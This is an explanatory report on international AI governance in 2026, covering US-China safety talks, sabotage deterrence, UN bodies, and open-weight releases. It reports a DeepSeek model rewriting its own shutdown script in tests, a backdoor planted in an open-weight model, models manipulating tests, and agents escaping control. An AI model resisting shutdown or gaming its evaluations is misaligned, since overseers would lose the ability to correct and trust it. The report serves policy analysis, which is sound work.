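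In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan suggests that Trump finds it easier to approve talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. But Chan also calls an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

If the two countries agreed to train nothing beyond today's best model, the limit could be either the best model in the world or each country's own best model. The first limit would let Chinese developers catch up, so the United States would give up its lead, while the second would commit China to staying behind. Each government has good reason to reject the version the other would prefer. A warning channel avoids this problem because neither side gives up any capability.

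Export controls have sharpened the disagreement. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. On 1 December China's commerce ministry listed these limits among American measures that it said departed from the two leaders' consensus, United Daily News reports. Bessent sees no contradiction, telling CNBC that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that this had nothing to do with keeping humans in charge of military decisions.

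Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes the Chinese economist Cui Fan, who thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. This seems a fair summary of Bessent's position. China has accepted that arrangement for talks and warnings, but would find it much harder to accept for limits on training, which it might see as another way to keep it behind.

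The controls could also make a later treaty harder to verify. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own. He thinks China is probably many years behind. But each Chinese factory that replaces a foreign supplier would make inspectors rely more on China's own records for their register of chips.

Trump's attitude is unclear. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A day later he announced the joint guardrails, and at the same press conference he repeated that whoever wins AI wins. He may object mainly to rules that other countries help write, which would leave room for a deal between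 two leaders but probably not for an independent inspectorate. Xi, by contrast, has called for broad international cooperation and more open-source AI, at least in public.

### A pact between countries that distrust each other

Wagman does not expect this mistrust to go away but argues that a pact could still work. The two countries disagree about privacy, censorship and military AI, but neither gains from losing control of a system that can copy itself, escape oversight or help someone cause a biological disaster. She would limit the negotiations to such catastrophes.

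Under her pact, the two countries would choose warning signs in advance, such as a rapid increase in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in computing power use. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than the safeguards against it, both countries would slow or pause specific kinds of development until the safeguards caught up, but the pact would set no permanent limit on the speed of development.

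The trigger would have to come early. Suppose the two governments measure an ability that doubles every four months, and they need six months to agree that a warning sign is real and to make their companies stop. In that time the ability would grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, so they would have to set the trigger at about a third of the level they considered dangerous, when many people would still think the alarm was premature. If they could act within three months, they could set it at about 60% of that level.

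Some signs would also be much easier to check than others. A rival may notice a new data centre or a large purchase of chips, but it would need the company or an insider to reveal how much of the company's research is done by AI, or whether a model has tried to manipulate a test. The evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside companies could collect such information, but Wagman points out that they would not solve the problem between states, since Beijing has no particular reason to believe an American evaluator.

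She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and asks only that detection be likely enough, and the consequences of cheating severe enough, that each government finds it better to comply. The same reasoning applied to penalties in the prisoner's dilemma.

Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. The task force's work suggests how this can succeed. Its members review each other's controls, and it publishes lists of countries whose controls are weak. Foreign banks then treat those countries with more suspicion, which costs the countries money. But this mainly puts pressure on countries that need access to the large financial centres, and nobody has similar power over the United States or China. If one of them cheated on an AI pact, the other could cut off trade or restart its own development, but either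 response would also hurt the country that made it.

Wagman shows that trust is not required. The argument depends heavily on the verification methods described earlier, however, and holds only if both governments fear an AI catastrophe more than they fear falling behind.

### Threatening sabotage instead

Another school of thought expects no agreement and relies on deterrence instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and the same Alexandr Wang describe one form, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

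Under this form of deterrence, each country would spy on its rivals' AI projects. If one of them seemed to be trying to dominate the others, or to be close to losing control of its AI, the others would disrupt its project. They might start by secretly corrupting a training run, then launch cyberattacks against the data centre or its power supply, and bomb the building if nothing else worked. A government that expected this would have little reason to begin such a project. Hendrycks and his co-authors think large AI projects are already so vulnerable that the world is more or less in this situation. They suggest making it more stable by telling rivals in advance what would provoke each kind of response, and by putting data centres far from cities.

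The threat of sabotage is attractive as a deterrent because it requires no signed agreement and can work even if sabotage isn't certain to succeed. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, racing alone earns 4 and joint restraint earns 3. If successful sabotage would leave the racer with nothing, a chance of success above one in four makes racing the worse choice.

The main objection is that neither side can tell when to act. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an unmistakable attack, whereas a saboteur has to strike before the dangerous system exists. A state that strikes too early has attacked a commercial data centre over something that might never have happened. If it waits until the danger is obvious, the developer may have copied the weights to other sites, and destroying the building would achieve very little. The best evidence would be inside the rival's laboratory, and a country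 that expects sabotage has good reason to hide it.

As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warned, the threat would also stop working once dangerous projects no longer needed large data centres. Until then, it would undermine the warning channel. If both countries planned to sabotage each other's AI projects, an American AI agent that strayed into a Chinese data centre would look like the start of an attack, and Beijing would have good reason to disbelieve a message calling it an accident.

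MIRI's draft treaty also permits sabotage as a last resort, so it partly overlaps with deterrence, but it states how large a training run may be. Under deterrence alone, a government would have to guess how much its rival will tolerate, and might learn the limit only after a data centre has been sabotaged.

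## The United Nations and smaller groups of states

An agreement between the United States and China would leave the other 191 members of the United Nations without a say. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess the evidence about AI and a dialogue where governments can discuss what to do. Both include these countries, but neither can restrict what anyone builds. Smaller groups of states have made more specific commitments, but these mostly leave out the countries or activities that matter most for catastrophic risk.

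### The panel and the dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI grew out of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology. An open call drew more than 2,600 candidates for its 40 seats, and the UN chose among them through an independent review, according to IT-Online, a South African technology news site. The members serve as individuals and do not represent governments or companies. They come from 37 countries. Germany has two members, as do the United States and China, which lead in AI and together hold a tenth of the seats.

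The AI panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, except that governments approve the summaries of the climate panel's reports line by line, while the AI panel has full control over its own text. This control keeps diplomats from softening the findings, but it also means that no government has endorsed them.

In its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns mainly that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may get it too late. Scher and colleagues use much the same reasoning to argue for an early halt. The panel can report that nobody can reliably control highly autonomous systems, but its mandate to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" prevents it from recommending that developers stop building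 them.

Part of the dilemma is that developers hold much of the evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that leading developers set their own thresholds for unacceptable risk, with no standard tests and no outside verification. Government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share. The panel has no better access, since it reviews existing research and cannot require a company to open a model for inspection.

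The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Every government had an equal seat, and companies, researchers and campaigners also took part. Many countries were new to such talks. According to UN figures cited by the panel, 118 countries, most of them in the global South, had not been involved in any of the major discussions on AI governance.

The meeting was for discussion and had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. It does not appear to have produced any commitment to limit or inspect AI. The next one is due in New York in May 2027, when governments will have the panel's next annual report.

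The General Assembly also confined both bodies to non-military AI, which excludes some of the uses that rival states fear most. Neither body can enter a data centre, order a test or punish a developer, so setting up an inspectorate would require a separate treaty. Only the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, can impose binding duties on every UN member.

### What governments asked for

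Before the Geneva meeting, the UN spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries get the computing power, skills and institutions they need to use and regulate AI.

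The submissions do not measure world opinion, because the participants were self-selected. A government that ranks capacity-building first may also care strongly about safety. But the UN depends on agreement among governments, so governments' priorities count for more than those of the campaigners and researchers who want safety to come first.

The governments' ranking makes sense because most of them have no frontier developer to restrain, and help in catching up is the easiest thing for them to get from the UN. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the dialogue's two chairs, says in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) that developing countries worry AI is advancing so fast that they may never recover if they fall behind.

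Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the negotiations for the Global Digital Compact, told Goldberg, host of the podcast Global Dispatches, that developing countries had asked whether the talk of safety was meant to block their access to AI. Some feared another Non-Proliferation Treaty, with one set of rules for the nuclear powers and another for everyone else. A treaty that froze AI at today's frontier could look very similar to the governments of Kenya or Indonesia.

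Dwan thinks governments have recently moved closer together on safety. Even so, a worldwide agreement will probably have to include money, technology or access to computing power for poorer countries. The United States and China are best able to provide these, but they would also be asked to slow down under a safety agreement. They would have to believe the danger was serious enough to justify doing both.

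The panel found that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data, and that safeguards designed elsewhere may miss local kinds of misuse, such as a scam in East Africa that uses mobile payments and local languages. Funding a testing institute in Kenya to look for such problems would both build the country's expertise and make AI safer.

Helping countries build large data centres is harder to reconcile with a treaty, because inspectors would have to monitor each new one. Countries could instead rent computing power in centres that inspectors already monitor. This would let them use AI but give them little control over it.

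### Does access strengthen the companies in the lead?

McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that the UN is pursuing two incompatible aims. The UN's scientific panel warns that a few companies control AI, but the UN also wants AI to spread quickly to every country, which requires those companies' investment and equipment. A government may pay a local firm to build a data centre and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud software and OpenAI's models.

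The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has proposed a Global Fund on AI, which the panel says may help countries pool resources. McNeil worries that if technology companies contribute chips, models and training instead of money, the fund will bring them new customers. He also criticises the panel for failing to recommend reforms that would redistribute control. This is a little unfair, because the panel has no mandate to recommend reforms. The criticism applies better to Guterres and the member states, who are free to propose them.

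Supporters of wider access can point to benefits that poorer countries would lose by waiting for a more competitive market. The panel reports that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The screening worked because existing clinics could treat the people who needed it. It would have been wrong to refuse those patients a useful test because an American company might profit from it.

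But McNeil is right that access and control are different, and the panel itself says that a country can gain access while losing control. A useful test for the proposed fund would be whether a hospital could keep its service running if a foreign supplier withdrew or raised its prices. The fund would help a country pass that test by paying for local engineers and for systems that work with several suppliers, but not by giving it credit with one cloud company.

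Even a well-designed fund would do little to reduce the concentration of frontier AI development, because better use of AI in a hundred countries would not by itself add a frontier developer in any of them. According to the panel, American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13.

### Three smaller groups

States that want to move faster than the UN have formed smaller groups. These three differ widely, and China belongs to none of them.

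| Group | Members | Purpose | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | First signatories included the EU, Britain, the United States and Israel | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on states that ratify it, once it takes effect |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States | Improve the testing of AI | None |
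| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United States | Protect AI technology and its supply chains | A declaration, not a treaty |

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, and countries elsewhere can join its AI convention. Parties must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights and provide remedies for people whose rights are violated. They must also consider whether to ban some uses, though the convention does not ban any itself.

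The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party may apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or deal with those companies in some other way.

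The exemption for research is the convention's biggest gap on catastrophic risk. Training a dangerous model would normally fall outside the convention until the developer released it. The exception for harmful testing might cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, but governments would have to agree on that interpretation, and a state could still cite national security. The convention also needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and no signatory appears to have ratified it in the first year.

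The network of institutes has no binding rules, but it does technical work that a stronger agreement would need. Governments founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that it took its present name, without the word "safety", after a meeting in San Diego, and that Britain became its coordinator. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) lists the ten members and says they met again this year in Seoul.

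The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first joint test in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, three standard tests of mathematics, reading and knowledge in several languages, none of which measures a dangerous ability. The network used the tests to compare methods, including how much randomness each team allowed in the model's answers and how long an answer could be.

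Such details can change a result. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly, but one institute's length limit cuts off a tenth of all answers. If the cuts fall equally on right and wrong answers, that institute will score the model at about 86%. A treaty that required safety measures above 90% would then apply to the model in one country but not in another. Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty, in which test results could trigger a pause, would need institutes to settle such differences in advance.

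Later exercises came closer to testing for real dangers. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the next exercise, which tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Of the ten members, all except the United States, where most frontier developers are based, took part in both exercises.

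The institutes can compare methods without American help, but their results will matter much more if American officials and companies use them. Membership of the network does not give an institute the right to test a model before release or to delay its release. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) suggests linking the institutes with the UN panel so that more countries influence what the institutes measure. This is a sensible idea and would cost little. The institutes have staff who can run tests, and the panel has members from countries without an institute.

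The San Francisco Declaration, a supply chain accord, is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in December 2025 to make its members less dependent on suppliers that could use their position to pressure them. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the signatories will work together against economic coercion and the theft or smuggling of sensitive AI technology. They also want to protect the ports, power supplies and computer networks on which AI depends.

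Better protection against theft would reduce proliferation, and action against smuggling would help keep any future register of chips accurate. But none of the reported commitments limits what members may train. According to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM, participants discussed five working groups and what they could deliver in six months. One would deal with security and resilience, but another would promote "pro-innovation policy frameworks".

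The group could gain power over the chip supply. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the agreement a week later. The Netherlands matters most because it is home to ASML. A group with that much control over chips could help enforce a treaty against countries that stayed outside it.

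The group's main purpose is currently to strengthen its members, and China has good reason to see it as part of the race. According to VOA, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded to the declaration by objecting to closed, exclusive groups. The State Department has said that Pax Silica does not aim to isolate any country, but this is unlikely to convince Beijing while the United States keeps tightening its export controls.

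### What happened to the talks on autonomous weapons

A worldwide treaty would avoid the problem of rival groups, but talks on autonomous weapons show how hard one is to reach. These weapons can select and attack targets without human control. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

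The convention's members met in Geneva in November and agreed to "elaborate" an accord by 2028, but left open whether it would be binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 of the 128 members wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Because the convention works by consensus, any member can block a decision. Russia's procedural objections had forced the cancellation of several meetings earlier that week.

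The talks still made some progress. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that experts now have a mandate to develop an agreement and recommend its legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. Critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) saw only another two-year delay.

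Consensus is difficult in a large group even when each member is unlikely to object. If each member independently has a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance that nobody objects is 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of members. That is 90% for a group of ten but 28% for a group of 128. Real objections are less random, since the states most likely to refuse a limit are those with the most to lose from it.

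For that reason, a different voting rule would solve only part of the problem. In October 2026, 163 states in a General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The Assembly does not need consensus, so its majority could start talks elsewhere. Governments did something similar with landmines. After talks under the weapons convention produced weak rules, they negotiated a ban outside it in 1997, and more than 160 states joined. The United States, Russia and China never did, and several of Russia's neighbours have since decided to leave.

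The landmine treaty was still worth having, because a country that gives up landmines spares its own people from them whatever Russia does. By contrast, a limit on training frontier models without the United States and China would cover only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest known clusters, and the AI race would continue almost unchanged.

### Broad membership or strong obligations

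A group that needs everyone's consent can demand no more than its most reluctant member will accept. A group that decides by majority can adopt stronger rules, but reluctant states may leave or refuse to join. Small groups of like-minded states avoid this problem but leave out the rivals they most need to restrain. The choice therefore depends on which countries a rule must cover to reduce a particular danger. A limit on the largest training runs may need to cover only two countries, but rules against misuse must cover many more, because criminals can operate from any country that ignores them.

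Aviation suggests that an international organization can sometimes have both broad membership and strong rules. Finlay cites the International Civil Aviation Organization, which governments created in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national rules and which contributed to a large fall in accidents. Airlines have a direct reason to meet its standards because they need permission to land in other countries. An AI developer, however, doesn't need a foreign government's permission to train a model, and a country that ignores a training limit might gain an advantage.

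The Montreal Protocol, the agreement that saved the ozone layer, is a better model for limits on AI. About two dozen countries signed it in 1987, including the main producers of the chemicals that damage the layer. It restricted trade with countries that stayed outside and gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. A fund later helped them pay for the change, and eventually every UN member joined. The parties can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote, so one government cannot keep an outdated limit in place.

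The same order could work for AI. The United States and China would first agree on limits and then offer other countries computing power and technical help to join, which would give governments the capacity-building they asked for. The comparison is weakest on cost, because manufacturers soon found substitutes for the chemicals and could keep selling refrigerators, while a developer that gives up training a more capable model has no substitute to sell.

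## Releasing model weights to everyone

A developer can give every country access to a capable model by publishing its weights, without negotiating with anyone. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and recent models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. But DeepSeek may keep the weights of some of its most capable future models private. In December 2026 it set conditions for releasing them (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026).

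Supporters of open weights believe that releasing weights makes AI safer, because more people can examine models and use them for defence. Opponents reply that a developer who releases a dangerous model can never take it back.

### What a release includes

Calling open-weight models open source, as people often do, is misleading. Open-source programmers publish the instructions they wrote so that others can read them, find mistakes and rebuild the program. A model's weights come from training rather than from a programmer, and nobody can tell what a model will do by reading billions of numbers. To rebuild the model, outsiders would also need the training data and the training code. The Cato Institute, in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, reserves "open source" for releases that include both.

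Most leading releases include neither. The phone maker Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash is typical, according to the European Open Source AI Index, which records what developers publish:

| Part of the model | What outsiders could do with it | Did Xiaomi publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the finished model | Run it and alter it | Yes |
| Weights of the base model, before its training as an assistant | Build a different assistant | Yes |
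| Technical report | Learn how Xiaomi designed and trained it | Yes, without peer review |
| Training code | Repeat the training | No |
| Datasheet on the training data | Check what the model learned from | No |

The licence sets out what users may legally do with these files. Xiaomi released its later MiMo-V2.5 models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use them commercially and train them further without asking permission.

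The files are free, but running a large model is expensive. *GLM-5.3*, the model's page on Hugging Face, lists 753 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 753 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80, so a user needs at least ten, which cost about $300,000 at 2025 prices. Users who can't afford that can rent the chips or use one of the 37 compressed versions listed on the page.

### Does release make AI safer?

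In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski argues that "safety is error correction". He says medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. He rejects "openness at all costs", but thinks a few private companies should not decide who may work on the most advanced AI. The safety argument for release relies on outsiders finding problems, researchers learning how to fix them, users depending less on a few companies, and defenders working faster.

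Releasing weights helps outsiders find some problems. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script for shutting it down. The model did so in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them. A tester with access only to the company's protected service would have found just the lower rate.

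Backdoors are almost impossible to find by testing, because the hidden behaviour appears only when the model meets a secret trigger. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery put one into an open-weight Alibaba model and warned that "almost nothing you run today would notice", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Microsoft and Nvidia therefore advise companies to check a model's cryptographic signature before they test its behaviour. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the file since the developer signed it, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor that the developer put in. Without the training data, outsiders have few other ways to check.

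Release also makes some safety research possible. Researchers need a model's weights to study the calculations inside it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses open models for some of its work on transparency, as it explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Other researchers can also repeat an experiment years later, because a downloaded model stays the same, whereas a company can change or withdraw an online one.

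But these researchers are studying models that are months behind the best closed ones, so they will be late to see any danger that first appears at the frontier. Konwinski wants to go well beyond open weights, with a public "research commons" that gives independent scientists enough computing power, and access to the best models, to work at the frontier.

Open weights make users less dependent on a single supplier, because a downloaded model keeps working even if the developer goes bankrupt or doubles its prices. Many companies can also offer the same model, and their competition pushes prices down toward the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains. However, the institute, an American think tank, is concerned that developers around the world now turn first to Chinese companies, which are subject to Beijing's laws and content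 rules.

Anyone who wants a better model next year still depends on whoever trains it, and DeepSeek's new policy shows that a company can stop publishing weights. Open models may also depend on closed ones. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation" of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning that Z.ai trained it to imitate their answers. Z.ai did not respond, and the claim is unproven. If it is true, open weights weaken the leading companies' hold on their customers much more than they reduce those companies' lead in developing AI.

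Hugging Face's experience is the best evidence that open weights can speed up defence. When it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents in July, guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

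Finding a software flaw doesn't protect users until developers fix it and users install the update, and attackers can exploit that delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October, researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. The attacks worked against six releases and cost about $1,000 each.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, who opposes releasing models with dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated, noting that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both are probably right about the cases they have in mind. Open models help defenders who have skilled staff and can act quickly, but they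 also make everyone else easier to attack.

### What the developer gives up

A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can add a filter, limit access or withdraw the model. Once it publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses these options. People downloaded GLM-5.3 about 410,000 times in one month, and its developer, Z.ai, cannot recall those copies.

A developer cannot undo the release of a dangerous model, which is a reason to wait when the evidence is unclear. If a model held back for three months turns out to be harmless, the developer can still release it, and users will have gone three months without it.

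The developer also can no longer monitor use, cut off abusers, or shut down an agent that has escaped human control. The provider of an online model can stop such an agent as long as it depends on the company's servers. If the agent runs on a downloaded model, someone has to find the machines running it before they can shut it down.

Finally, people who have the weights can alter or remove the model's built-in safeguards. AISI says that training a model to refuse harmful requests is often easy to reverse. Microsoft and Nvidia warn that users who adapt a model for ordinary work can also accidentally weaken its protections without making it less capable.

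Some recent models had few safeguards to remove. AISI tested the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and met little resistance from either. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 also helped with attacks when the two institutes tested it together.

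Closed models are not safe either, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. But after an incident, a company can improve a closed model's safeguards for every user.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How much a release matters depends partly on how long closed models have been able to do the same things. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind closed ones.

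The estimate uses an index that combines scores from many standard tests (benchmarks). For each day from January to late May, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the scores. It counted the closed model as not significantly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

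This test is lenient. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. A strict comparison therefore puts Kimi at least five months behind, although the difference in scores is small enough to be uncertain. When Epoch AI required open models to score higher outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

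The real gap may be wider still. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. Companies with closed models also don't always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. It also says that private tests can exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may not run them properly.

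AISI, which looked only at hacking, estimated in July that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, based on two kinds of test. One consisted of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, some of which normally require an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

The other kind of test measured whether a model could carry out a long attack by itself. AISI built simulated computer networks, including a company network that takes 32 steps to break into, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer such networks. The networks also had no defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected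 company. But AISI made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Its results don't cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, which suggests that open models are catching up. But in October Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's own cyber index, was six to seven months behind. The two organisations used different tests, so it is too early to say whether the gap is still shrinking.

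The lag also gives defenders time to prepare. Once a closed model can carry out a new kind of attack, companies with access to it can look for the weaknesses it would exploit and fix them before everyone can download a similar model. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models. At the usual lag of four to seven months, open models would have matched them between August and November, though AISI warns that past lags do not predict whether open models will repeat such jumps.

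Four to seven months is a short time for an organisation with old equipment. If a hospital needs nine months to replace a vulnerable system and a capable open model arrives after five, the hospital is exposed for four months. Many defenders won't have even the full period. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Registration keeps out some criminals, but an organisation that cannot get access may have to wait for an open model, which attackers will get on the same day.

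### What one more release adds

A model can have alarming abilities and still make little difference if people can already get the same help elsewhere. The marginal-risk test therefore asks how much a particular release adds:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The effect of releasing a model's weights depends on what people could use otherwise, such as an existing open model, a closed model with safeguards, or a search engine.

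GLM-5.2 is a good example because two governments have tested it. CAISI judged that it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out in June 2026, so its release did give people who wanted a model without restrictions a more capable option. On AISI's short tasks, it was a modest step up from DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was already about as good as Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released less than three months after Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 had a larger lead on the longer attacks, where V4-Pro did not match even a weaker Anthropic model.

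GLM-5.2 added no new ability compared with closed models, since Anthropic's Opus 4.8 was better at hacking and already available to the public. But Anthropic can watch for misuse and ban users, so criminals could not fully substitute Opus 4.8 for GLM-5.2. Price probably made little difference, since AISI estimated that a long attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $1 with V4-Pro.

The release therefore seems to have added a moderate risk from hacking, mainly by letting attacks run longer without supervision. This risk has to be weighed against the benefit to defenders such as Hugging Face. The evidence on biology is too limited for a similar judgement, because CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer questions does not show how useful its answers would be. Nobody has measured expected harm in either case, since tests of what a model can do don't measure how many people will use it to cause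 damage.

How much GLM-5.3 added to what open models could already do depends on the ability measured. In Z.ai's own tests, it found 84.5% of a set of known security flaws, compared with 80% for Kimi K3, so it added little at finding flaws. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4. A single overall score could have hidden this jump from GLM-5.2's 24.4, when none of the other open models in the comparison scored above 40.

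Small increases in risk can also add up to a large one. If developers may release any model that adds no more than 10% to the existing risk, five releases in a row could each meet this condition and together increase the risk by 61%. The marginal-risk test is a good way to compare a release with the alternatives, but someone also needs to decide how much total risk is acceptable.

### Releasing a model in stages or with conditions

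Developers can release a model in stages. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while it tested and strengthened the safeguards and gave selected security partners early access. Two weeks may be enough for a few software companies to repair urgent flaws, but it is very little time for their customers to install the repairs. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were released.

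A longer delay would help more, but only if nobody else released a similar model in the meantime. Otherwise, the developer would lose customers to a faster competitor, and defenders would not gain the extra time. Developers could avoid this by agreeing on a minimum delay for models with dangerous abilities, but the agreement would have to include the Chinese companies that currently lead in open weights.

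A developer can also use a licence to forbid certain uses, such as developing weapons. This can influence a company that fears a lawsuit, but a criminal will ignore it. The developer would also have to discover the violation and find a court able to punish it, which may be difficult if the user is in another country.

Competition seems to discourage restrictions too. A business choosing between two similar models will usually prefer the one with fewer legal conditions. Epoch AI classifies the licences of DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) as restricted, but those of later models from both companies as unrestricted.

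DeepSeek's policy sets thresholds for release. The company will assess each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. It will then compare the model with its competitors, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

| Level | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open models | Standard checks |
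| L2 | At least as capable as the best open models, but behind the best closed ones | Further assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee; possibly a staged release |
| L3 | At least as capable as the best closed models in one or more areas | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin; otherwise DeepSeek may delay, restrict or replace the model |

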